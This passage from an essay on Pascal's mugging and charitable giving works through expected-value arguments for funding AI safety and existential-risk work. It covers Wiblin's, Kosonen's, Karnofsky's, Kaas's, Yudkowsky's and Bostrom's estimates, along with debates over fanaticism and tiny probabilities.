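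The comparison with voting is a weaker answer to Karnofsky, who had said that he didn't object to low probabilities as such. Beckstead could cite a published estimate of the odds that one vote decides an election because researchers can study polls and past results, but nobody had comparable records for preventing extinction. Voters may also have reasons to vote that don't depend on deciding the result. When Thornley's essay prompted the same comparison in 2026, one reader replied that everyone who votes helps maintain democracy, whether or not their vote is decisive.

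### Wiblin's defence of small but real chances

Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, extended the comparison from voters to campaign volunteers. He estimated a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. He guessed that a talented person who devoted a lifetime to averting a major global catastrophe had a chance of success only "an order of magnitude or two lower".

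That gives a range from one in a million to one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill 7 billion people, a life's work would save between seven and 7,000 lives in expectation. Saving 7,000 lives through VillageReach would cost about $7 million, more than most people could ever donate. Saving seven would cost about $7,000, which many professionals could give in a year. Wiblin thought the payoff was many orders of magnitude larger than that of any election, but at the bottom of his range, saving people now alive would not be enough on its own to justify the career.

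He also objected to any rule under which people should ignore chances below a fixed level. Suppose the level is one in a million, and 100 people could each add a one in 10 million chance of success to the same project. Under the rule, each person should refuse if they decide alone. If they decide as a group, their joint chance is about one in 100,000, so they should go ahead. The work and the payoff are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why deciding as a group should matter.

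In *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, Wiblin (2015) worked through an example of what somebody in the field might believe. This person might put the chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years at 10%, and the chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier at 30%. Five suitable researchers who start now and work on it for their whole careers would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplied by the 10% chance of superintelligence, this gives the team a 0.03% chance of making a superintelligence significantly more aligned with human values, which is 0.006% per researcher, or about one in 17,000.

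These numbers do not rely on an enormous number of future people. Wiblin compared the work to basic science or an outsider's political campaign, which also have a low and uncertain chance of success. He accepted that a critic might find the figures far too optimistic, be unsure whether the work would help or harm, or prefer to wait. He wanted critics to argue for those objections instead of calling the work a Pascal's mugging.

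That is a fair request, but the example still depends on the team's 0.3 percentage points. Wiblin checked this figure by noting that five people would increase the effort then under way by 20%. This shows that the team would be a large part of a small field, but not that the field was making progress. If its approach could not succeed, 20% more work would not improve the odds. The result is also at least 60 times higher than his 2012 range for a whole career. The two estimates describe slightly different achievements, and the later one was only an illustration, but the gap shows how much such figures can vary.

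One gift funds much less than a whole research career. If each of the five researchers works for 40 years, paying one of them for one year buys a two-hundredth of the team's chance, or about one in 670,000. In the "Safety Culture" model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year. If a solution would save 7 billion people, a gift of that size saves about 10,500 lives in expectation, at a little under $10 each. That is roughly 75 times less cost-effective than Salamon's estimate and about 100 times more cost-effective than VillageReach.

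*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests a more definite test, that a risk of at least one in a million should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against risks that small. If the test applies to the chance of making a difference, Wiblin's researcher passes easily, the donor who pays for a year of the work just passes, and Beckstead's lifetime donor, at one in a billion, falls short by a factor of 1,000.

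### Judging small chances together

The donor might still pass if the test applied to everyone's gifts together. Beckstead cited the philosopher Derek Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake the chapter describes is ignoring a small chance when an act could affect a great many people or when people will take the same chance many times. Another is judging an act only by its own effects when it belongs to a set of acts that together do great good or harm.

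Parfit illustrated the first mistake with nuclear engineers. Suppose a reactor has 1,000 components, each with a one in a million chance of causing a disaster on any given day. An engineer who dismissed every chance of that size would accept about a 63% risk of disaster over 1,000 days.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) applies this kind of reasoning to donors. Her example is Shivani, who has $10,000 and could save about 2.5 lives by giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation. The same money would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion if she spent it on AI safety, one in 50 trillion on preventing pandemics, or one in 33,000 trillion on detecting asteroids.

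Kosonen considers an objection she calls the No Difference Argument, which divides the future into three possibilities: AI causes a catastrophe whatever Shivani does, AI causes no catastrophe whatever she does, or her gift determines whether AI causes one. If she ignores chances as low as one in 10 billion, she must ignore the third possibility. Giving to AI safety then achieves no more than doing nothing, and she should give to the malaria charity.

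Shivani's figure for AI safety is a one in 100 trillion chance per dollar. Beckstead's figure of one in a billion for someone who gives $100,000 over a lifetime implies the same rate. At that rate, the malaria charity does more for people alive today, even if Shivani doesn't ignore small chances. A $10,000 gift to AI safety would have a one in 10 billion chance of saving 7 billion people, which is 0.7 of a life on average.

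Kosonen answers the No Difference Argument with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems could each fire at it for a small cost, but each has only a tiny chance of hitting it. If a million systems fire, each with a one in a million chance, the probability of at least one hit is 63%. But if every operator ignores one-in-a-million chances, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. Parfit called such cases Each-We Dilemmas, because when each person does what is better by a theory's standard, the group does worse by that same standard.

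Her solution is for people who ignore tiny chances to first ask whether the group has a chance worth considering. According to *Summary*, a digest of her 2023 working paper, she estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. She assumes that the risk over the next century is 0.1% and that the money would remove a hundredth of it. With a 10% risk, the same calculation gives one in 1,000.

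The answer depends heavily on whom the donor counts as part of the group. At about $500,000 a year, the Singularity Institute would have needed 2,000 years to spend $1 billion. At Kosonen's rate, one year of its budget would have reduced the risk by one in 200 million, saving 35 expected lives. The same money would have saved about 500 through VillageReach. Even the billion-dollar group's chance of making the difference would be too small for the 18th-century naturalist Buffon, who proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, roughly that of a 56-year-old dying on a given day.

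A reader of the digest asked why the group's chance should matter to a donor who cannot control what the rest of the group does. Shivani can decide where her own $10,000 goes, but she cannot direct $1 billion. Kosonen discusses two possible answers. One is that people should follow the rules that would work best if everyone followed them. The other is that Shivani's decision is evidence about what similar people will decide, so she should choose as if choosing for all of them. The reader was not convinced that a strict utilitarian, who judges each act by its results, could use the group's chance in this way.

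But donors need to appeal to the group's chance of success only if they have already decided to ignore small chances. An operator who multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake will see that a one in a million chance of saving 7 billion people is worth 7,000 lives, and will fire without considering anyone else's duty. The asteroid case is most useful against critics who accept large collective efforts but would dismiss each person's contribution to them.

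In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine a motive that leads donors to make the same mistake. Many people prefer fighting poverty to reducing existential risk, even when they think the second has the higher expected value, and they say this is because they are averse to risk. That explains their preference only if they dislike the risk that their *own* gift will achieve nothing. Caution about how the whole world turns out would give them no such reason to avoid reducing the risk of extinction.

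Suppose that 10,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose certainty, they save 10,000 lives. If they all gamble and their results are independent, they will save about 20,000, and almost certainly more than 10,000. So if every donor insists on being sure to make a difference personally, about 10,000 more people die.

### When small chances add up

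The last example works because the gambles are independent. If all 10,000 donors backed a single project that would either succeed or fail, there would be a 99% chance that they saved nobody. Bostrom's mugger is an extreme case of this. Even if a million people gave him their wallets, the chance that he has magical powers would still be one in a quadrillion.

Donors to AI safety fall somewhere between the voters and the mugger's victims. Some of their uncertainty is about whether another month of research will make the difference, and more gifts improve those odds. The rest is about whether research can make a powerful AI safe at all, and whether anyone who builds one will use the results. If the answer to either is no, additional gifts are wasted. The comparison with voting therefore needs evidence that the collective effort has a real chance of success.

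Voters have this evidence, because officials count the votes and someone takes office. Cancer researchers have some too, since their field produces treatments that work. The institute's donors had much less. A reader of *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* warned that when a charity claims to be the best use of money, the claim is little evidence that it's true, because dishonest or deluded people would say the same. He suggested asking for solid achievements in mathematics or computer science, which capable researchers would already have and impostors would find hard to fake. The commercial innovation that Karnofsky had suggested would serve the same purpose.

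Donors also need to know whether their gifts make a catastrophe more or less likely, which is harder than knowing which candidate a vote helps. Another reader of Thornley's essay observed that most people in AI safety seem to think some respected projects are making a catastrophe more likely, but they disagree about which ones. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the largest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI was helping to create DeepMind and OpenAI, which then sped up AI development.

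Treating the donors as a group does not solve this problem, because any harm they do also adds up. Suppose a donor is 55% confident that the field's work reduces the risk, and thinks it otherwise increases the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit then falls by nine-tenths, from Beckstead's seven lives to 0.7. If the donor's confidence is below 50%, each additional donor makes the expected outcome worse.

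## Whether a very large estimate should be believed

Even a donor who is willing to act on small chances has to ask whether an estimate like eight lives per dollar is right. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011), Karnofsky argued that donors should not take such figures at face value, even if they are as likely to be too low as too high. He wrote that donors who rely on rough calculations leave out what they already know about how much good a gift usually does.

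### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging five stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the older one. To handle this problem, the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all with the site's average score of 3.66. The same method would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

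A charity estimate has no number of reviews, so Karnofsky measured its reliability by how far it was likely to be from the truth. Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. The model uses two bell curves. One is the prior, which describes how much good the donor would expect an action to do before seeing any estimate. The other describes the error in the estimate. If the prior is centred on zero, the adjustment is:

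adjusted estimate = raw estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The standard deviation measures how widely a curve spreads, and the variance is its square. About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. In Karnofsky's example, the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that an action is worth 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Calculation | Adjusted estimate |
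|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) | 8 |
| 1 | 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) | 5 |
| 3 | 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 9) | 1 |
| 10 | 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 100) | about 0.1 |

In the last row, a worthless action would receive an estimate of 10 or more about one time in six by chance. Almost no actions are really worth 10 under this prior. A donor who sees the estimate should therefore conclude that the action is probably ordinary and got a high estimate by chance.

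In a Pascal's mugging, the error in the estimate grows with the size of the promise. Karnofsky supposed that an action has an estimated value of X, but that the estimate is so rough that the right figure could easily be zero or 2X. If the standard deviation of the error is X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), or just under 1/X. The mugger therefore makes his offer less attractive by raising it, since an offer of 10 has an adjusted value of about 0.1 and an offer of 1,000 about 0.001.

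Karnofsky contrasted this with what people often say in defense of large estimates, that even if the calculation is 99.99% likely to be wrong, the remaining 0.01% is enough. For an offer of 1 million, that reasoning leaves a value of 100, whereas his formula leaves one-millionth. It shrinks every estimate by the same factor, so a mugger can overcome the reduction by naming a larger number. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, continues Bostrom's dialogue. In it, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities, and they consider how far this would protect him from future muggers.

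Independent evidence can make a large estimate more believable, a point Karnofsky developed in a follow-up GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If ten independent estimates are all 10, each with an error of 10, the adjusted value rises from 0.1 for a single estimate to about 0.9. With 100 of them, it rises to 5. But the estimates have to be independent at every step. If they all rely on the same guess about whether research can make AI safe, agreement about everything else does little to support that guess.

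Karnofsky did not expect donors to use the formula. He wrote that he could not usefully say what the right prior for charities was, and that he trusted his intuitions more than the model. In the comments, Amodei compared explicit expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. He also wrote that the existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

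Nobody can check an unstated prior, and small changes to it can change the result a lot. A reader, David Barry, showed this with an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating a parasitic disease. He assumed that the figure came from the top 5% of the range. On that assumption, a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by only a factor of ten.

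### Whether the prior is too sceptical

Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped run the charity recommender Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next, because so few people are that far above the average of 100. But he did not think a bell curve was the right prior for a Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky answered that the bell curve was a more reasonable approximation than Ord believed, and that most of his own argument did not depend on it.

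The shape of the prior matters because a bell curve has very thin tails. Ten standard deviations above the centre, its height is about 2 × 10^-22 of its peak. A donor with such a prior has practically ruled out an action worth that much before anyone produces an estimate.

Steven Kaas made this the centre of a long reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013). He was the commenter steven0461, who had restated Salamon's figure as a one-in-a-billion chance per dollar. The institute, by then called MIRI, paid him to write the reply.

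Kaas accepted Karnofsky's basic point and illustrated it with an imaginary device invented by a charity. The device has a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. An analyst then reports that it is worth 100. The analyst gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, which makes this report four times as likely when it is true as when it is false. The expected value still rises only to about 0.54, because a value of 100 was so improbable to begin with.

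He argued that this could not turn work on existential risk from a good investment into a bad one, because only an extreme prior would reduce the estimates enough. Even the second row of Karnofsky's table depends on a very unlikely event. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 or more should occur less than once in a trillion times. Yudkowsky had pointed out that someone who sees such an estimate should doubt the model.

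Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft of Kaas's post, gave vaccination in poor countries as a real example of an outlier. It appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich countries. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is more than four standard deviations above the median is only one in tens of thousands, and the chance that it is more than seven above is one in hundreds of billions.

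Shulman also offered a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting for a very long time, then some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, have been immensely cost-effective. A donor with Karnofsky's prior is almost certain that no charity is immensely cost-effective. The donor must therefore conclude, without looking at any evidence about humanity's future, that humanity will die out early or stagnate.

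Beckstead answered that this does not follow if ordinary good works also shape the distant future. He added that the prior should describe how much good people could reasonably have expected from an action, not how much it actually did. The fact that some shares soared does not show that investors could have known they were cheap. This is a good reply to examples chosen with hindsight, but it does not answer Shulman's vaccination example, because experiments had shown donors that vaccines work.

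Kaas also tried a prior with much thicker tails. It gives a charity a one in 1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, which is roughly VillageReach's level, and a one in a million chance of saving at least 100,000. He thought evidence could overcome even the one in a million odds, because most charities are easy to rule out. Nobody produces plausible calculations showing that a local feel-good charity is extraordinarily effective. Similarly, the odds against meeting a particular friend in a foreign country may be billions to one, but people who meet one there soon become sure that they have.

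However, Salamon's figure of 8 million lives per $1 million is 80 times Kaas's 100,000. Under the same prior, the chance of finding a charity at least that good is about one in 700 million. A friend's face is also much better evidence than a rough calculation. Strangers rarely look and talk exactly like someone we know, but a hopeful researcher can easily arrive at eight lives per dollar when the true figure is close to zero.

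Karnofsky based his sceptical prior mainly on experience. He thought rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, and that few of them had worked out. Kaas replied that if each project had only a 10% chance of success, a few failures would tell us little. The chance that all of them would fail is 59% for five such projects and about 0.5% for 50. So the argument depends on how many comparable projects there have been, and neither writer compiled a list.

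Kaas also warned that a donor can count the same doubt twice. If the person making an estimate has already lowered it because it looked too good to be true, a donor who lowers it again for the same reason will end up with an estimate that is too low.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky commented on Kaas's post that he agreed with its title and always had. He thought his argument counted only against charities that appeal to the size of the stakes and give donors no good reason to expect their work to succeed.

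He also said Kaas had misunderstood the prior, which described how good an action was compared with the alternatives, not how many lives were at stake. It therefore implied nothing about whether humanity had a great future. Suppose action A has a one in 10 billion chance of saving 10^30 lives and action B has a 50% chance of saving one. A appears to be worth 10^20 lives and B half a life. A donor can doubt that A is so much better without doubting that 10^30 people could live. The estimate of A's chance might be too high, or the calculation might leave out most of the good that B does.

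Karnofsky suspected that people who made Pascalian arguments tended to neglect "flow-through effects". Someone whose life is saved may help others, who help others in turn, and this may eventually lead to a small chance of an enormous benefit. Beckstead had made a similar point about "ripple effects". Kaas accepted that, with such effects included, preventing extinction was no longer astronomically better than saving lives in other ways. He still guessed that direct work on existential risk was better, because so few people were doing it.

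To match A in this way, B would need about a one in 10 billion chance of saving the same 10^30 lives. Nobody can rule that out, but that figure is no better supported than the estimate for A.

The reply is also much less useful against Salamon's estimate, which counts only people already alive. Kaas's rough calculation for this group assumed that a poor country of 100 million people brings forward humanity's future technology by one month. Each person's share is then about 26 thousandths of a second. Around 1.8 people die every second, so if the technology prevents those deaths, saving one person through aid indirectly saves about another 0.05. (Kaas gave one-fortieth, or 0.025, which seems to leave out the 1.8.) An extra 5% closes very little of a gap of 8,000 times.

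Karnofsky argued that a person can be persuaded of something despite starting with a tiny prior. If someone promises to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, each number starts with a probability of about 10^-100, but a listener will probably believe whichever number is announced. Kaas's example of the friend abroad makes the same point. He and Karnofsky agreed that a charity working on existential risk needs a strong case for its likely impact, though Karnofsky thought they probably disagreed about whether MIRI had made one.

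### The leverage penalty

Hanson's leverage penalty lowers the probability that one person can affect a vast number of others. If one person controls the fate of a million people, only one person is in control for every million who are not. Someone who knows nothing about their own place in the world should therefore think the chance that they are the one in control is only about one in a million. In general, the chance of deciding the fate of N people is about 1/N, and multiplying it by N gives about one expected life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

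Yudkowsky examined the leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (May 2013). In his example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros) for five dollars, and the listener refuses because of the penalty. The listener still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky, which fills with blue fire while people scream in the next street.

A listener who starts by giving a claim a probability of one in a googolplex could never see enough evidence to believe it. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim, so this one would need more than a googol bits. A person's eyes send the brain about 100 million bits per second, so receiving that many would take far longer than a lifetime. The chance that the listener's neurons had rearranged themselves and made them hallucinate the evidence would also always be higher than one in a googolplex.

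The same rule would interfere with science. In Yudkowsky's second story, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Those people would never exist if we destroyed ourselves, so the equations imply that we can affect them all. Her colleague rejects the equations for that reason alone, and no observation could change his mind.

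Yudkowsky then proposed a partial solution. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion/N. With N lives at stake, the expected number saved is a billion, so the listener should pay. The listener now responds in proportion to the evidence, whatever number the mugger names. But he pays while still almost certain that the money will do no good, and Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious". If Yudkowsky saw the sky open himself, he would reconsider whether his original probability had been sensible, but he would not do so merely because the mugger asked him to imagine it.

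On its own, the penalty leaves one expected life for every possible N, so the sum over all N is infinite. Yudkowsky thought that combining this penalty with the older one for complicated hypotheses would keep the total finite. He called this his best current idea, but still described the problem as "wide-open".

Yudkowsky was less worried about what the penalty implied for people who hope to influence the whole future. He supposed that the galaxies within reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of those people is about 10^-68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thought that looking around the room provided enough evidence, because hardly anyone in such a universe would have the experiences of an early human on Earth. Being one of perhaps 10,000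 people who make a major contribution to saving the future is ten million times less likely still, but overcoming that takes only about 23 more bits. He argued that anyone who dismisses such a person as too special to be real should also doubt being on Earth.

This answer seems to assume too much. Looking around a room is good evidence that we live on Earth, but the room would look the same if humanity were going to die out next century. Kaas listed other explanations for what we see, including that interstellar colonisation is impossible, that some future technology makes extinction almost inevitable, and that we are living in a simulation of the past. The leverage penalty favours all of these over a future in which we decide the fate of galaxies.

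Yudkowsky wrote under Kaas's post that a future of 10^50 lives needed "just 166 bits of evidence". One reader objected that this was a lot to ask of a novel argument, and Yudkowsky admitted that "just" was a strange word. He wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that applying the essay's lessons to real charities was probably a bad idea.

### Applying the corrections to eight lives per dollar

The leverage penalty is mild for Salamon's estimate, which involves only 7 billion people. At eight lives per dollar, a donor who gives $100,000 over a lifetime saves 800,000 expected lives. If everyone starts with one expected life, this donor needs evidence that favours the larger figure by 800,000 to one, or about 20 bits. Someone who gives the same amount to VillageReach saves about 100 lives and needs about seven bits. The difference is 13 bits, as much evidence as correctly calling 13 coin tosses in a row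 would provide. A charity could supply that much evidence, but it would have to concern whether the institute's work would prevent a catastrophe, which donors can't learn by observing their immediate surroundings.

Karnofsky's adjustment could be far more severe. Steinhardt had said that a donor's prior should be strongly against a figure like eight lives per dollar. Kaas treated the estimate as either correct or worthless, and calculated that aid would do more for people now alive only if the estimate had at most about a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. He guessed that Salamon's figure was too high, but not by a factor of 10,000.

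A middle course is to use a log-normal prior, in which the bell curve describes orders of magnitude instead of the values themselves. Suppose that a typical charity is 100 times less cost-effective than VillageReach, that the prior's standard deviation is a factor of ten, and that Salamon's estimate is 8,000 times VillageReach's. The result then depends on how large her error is likely to be:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value compared with VillageReach |
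|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 34 times as good |
| Factor of 100 | 1.3 times as good |
| Factor of 1,000 | 0.4 times as good |

The estimate breaks even at an error of about a factor of 140. With the normal prior from Karnofsky's mugging example, and VillageReach's value as the unit, the same estimate would be adjusted down to about one eight-thousandth of VillageReach's value. The shape of the prior can therefore affect the result more than anything in Salamon's calculation.

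Her figure depends on five guesses: four probabilities and the amount of work to divide the benefit by. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the combined error is about a factor of 12, and the institute easily beats VillageReach. If each is typically wrong by a factor of ten, it is about a factor of 170, and the institute falls slightly behind.

The errors are unlikely to be symmetric. The product of Salamon's four probabilities is 7.7%, which could be at most 13 times too low but thousands of times too high. A log-normal prior also excludes charities that do harm, though Ord had pointed out that some health programmes have negative effects. Allowing for either problem would make the estimate fail at an error smaller than a factor of 140.

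## Whether the case needs astronomical stakes, and whether they may decide it

Salamon counted only people already alive, so a small enough chance of success would have undermined her estimate. In two papers, Bostrom counted everyone who could live if humanity survives. On his numbers, a far smaller chance of success than any in Salamon's talk would be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Critics had this kind of reasoning in mind when they spoke of Pascal's mugging.

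### Bostrom's future lives

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) says that if people will one day settle other galaxies, each year of delay loses all the lives those galaxies could have supported in that year. Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, should still care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion.

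Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), put the stakes in lives. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. A larger estimate includes other galaxies and minds that run on computers. It comes to 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of a century each, and Bostrom allowed only a 1% chance that it was right. He then multiplied each estimate by a minute reduction in risk:

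| | Life on Earth only | Space and computer minds |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives | 10^16 | 10^52 |
| Chance that the estimate is right | not applied | 1% |
| Reduction in risk, in words | a millionth of a percentage point | a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point |
| Reduction in risk, as a probability | 10^-8 | 10^-20 |
| Product | 10^8 lives | 10^30 lives |
| Result stated in the paper | 10^8 lives | 10^20 lives |

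The first calculation is correct, but the second is not. The paper gives the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20, while Bostrom's inputs give 10^30, ten billion times more. Correcting the error strengthens his conclusion, but it's a bad sign that an error this large makes no practical difference. The same error in Salamon's calculation would have turned eight lives per dollar into less than a billionth of a life.

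Bostrom wrote that one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any "ordinary" good. His own recommendation was more careful. He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He still thought reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, a claim Karnofsky had rejected in 2012.

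Bostrom did not think the danger itself was tiny. He reported that people who had studied existential risk typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%, though they relied heavily on subjective judgement. He used tiny reductions in risk to show how little a project would need to achieve to be worthwhile if the future is that large. He gave no evidence that any particular donation would achieve even that much.

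Like the 2010 estimate of a billion billion lives per dollar, both calculations give future people the same weight as present people. Bostrom called this a simplification.

### The Vox article and its critics

In August 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews used Bostrom's figures against charities working on AI risk. He had just attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. His Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reports that several people there called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with preventing an AI catastrophe.

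When Matthews expressed doubts, people commonly answered that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk would outweigh global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he replied with the example of a wizard who says humanity will die out unless somebody pays him $10 to cast a spell. If there is one chance in 10^20 that the wizard is right, the $10 saves 10^32 lives on average.

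Matthews also complained that the probabilities were "literally just made up". He imagined two possible effects of giving $1,000 to MIRI, which his critic Scott Alexander read as reductions in risk of 10^-17 and 10^-66. With 10^52 lives at stake, the first reduction would save an expected 10^35 lives and the second far less than one. Matthews did not believe that anyone understood AI well enough to tell the two apart. Szabo had made the same complaint using probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion, which differ by a factor of only a million.

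Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that nothing anyone discusses has a probability as low as 10^-66. To show this, he described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when several things happen to him at once:

- A tornado carries him off (10^-12 in any given second).
- A meteorite hits him (10^-16).
- Terrorists blow him up (10^-15).
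- A newspaper lands on his face and reports that the election was between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders (10^-4) and ended in a tie (10^-2).
- He has also won the lottery twice in a row (10^-16).

These probabilities multiply to 10^-65. Anyone who thinks a donation to MIRI has a 10^-66 chance of preventing disaster therefore thinks this story is ten times more likely. Alexander concluded that Matthews had added zeros until the answer agreed with his intuition. He also pointed out that the yearly chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth is well above 10^-66, so Bostrom's argument would apply to asteroids even if it failed for AI.

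One of Alexander's inputs shows how hard small probabilities are to judge. He put the chance of an election between Trump and Sanders at one in 10,000. Within a year Trump was the Republican nominee and Sanders had finished second for the Democratic nomination.

His comparison also leaves out the chance that a gift does harm. If a gift is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its net effect can be far smaller than either chance, without any freak accidents. The two chances are very unlikely to match to 66 decimal places, so the net effect is probably larger than 10^-66 in size, but the gift could raise the risk overall.

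Alexander did not fully act on the argument himself. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, and wrote that he couldn't justify this except as a way of staying sane.

Other critics said that Matthews had chosen the wrong target. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, pointed out that Matthews had offered no argument that useful safety research had less than a one in 100 chance of success. Carey added that someone who is uncertain about such claims should guess "somewhere closer to 50%", to avoid mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. This can't be right as a general rule, because someone who knows only that a lottery has many tickets should not give each ticket a 50% chance of winning.

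MIRI quoted Yudkowsky's 2013 rejection of Pascalian reasoning and wrote that nobody should donate "just in case". Bostrom had told a panel at the conference that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. He later explained to MIRI that he had meant each member of the audience individually. This doesn't show that Matthews misreported the people he talked to. Carey himself thought it fair to call people's continued use of the argument "a bit awkward".

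### The argument that tiny chances are enough

Several philosophers have defended the reasoning that MIRI disowned. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) begins with a donor who has $2,000. The money will certainly prevent one death if spent on malaria nets. It could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many happy lives. The chance that the donation makes the difference could be one in 10^100.

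Fanaticism is the view that the donor should choose the research, or at least some long shot like it. More exactly, for any probability above zero and any modest good, there is some finite good so large that having that chance of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain. Expected value theory implies this when value has no upper limit, but Wilkinson wanted to defend fanaticism without assuming that theory.

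*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains the main argument with a story. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. You accept. He then offers 100 years with 99.9% of your current probability, and continues like this until you have made 50,000 trades.

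| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 90% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks good, because it multiplies the reward by ten and gives up only a thousandth of the remaining chance. But together they exchange a certain year for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky options has to accept one of three unpleasant conclusions:

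- A *reckless* theory accepts the whole series of trades.
- A *timid* theory refuses one of them, and would still refuse if the devil raised that reward to any finite size.
- A *non-transitive* theory approves of every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. If 10^100 happy years are already almost as good as any life could be, living ten times as long would add very little. This is easier to believe about one person's life than about many people's lives, because it is hard to see why saving a billionth person should matter less than saving the first.

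A ceiling on the value of the whole world also has strange effects. If happy lives add less value as their total grows, a donor choosing between malaria nets and a long shot might first have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson considers such arguments about distant events much stronger than the series of trades, which he admits a critic could resist by refusing one of the trades. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind the arguments about distant events also conflict with fanaticism, although restricted versions support it.

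People handle small probabilities badly, which is a reason to be wary of dismissing fanaticism as absurd. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and others in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good reasons to distrust anyone who ignores a 1% chance, but they are much weaker evidence about a chance of one in 10^100, which no experiment could test.

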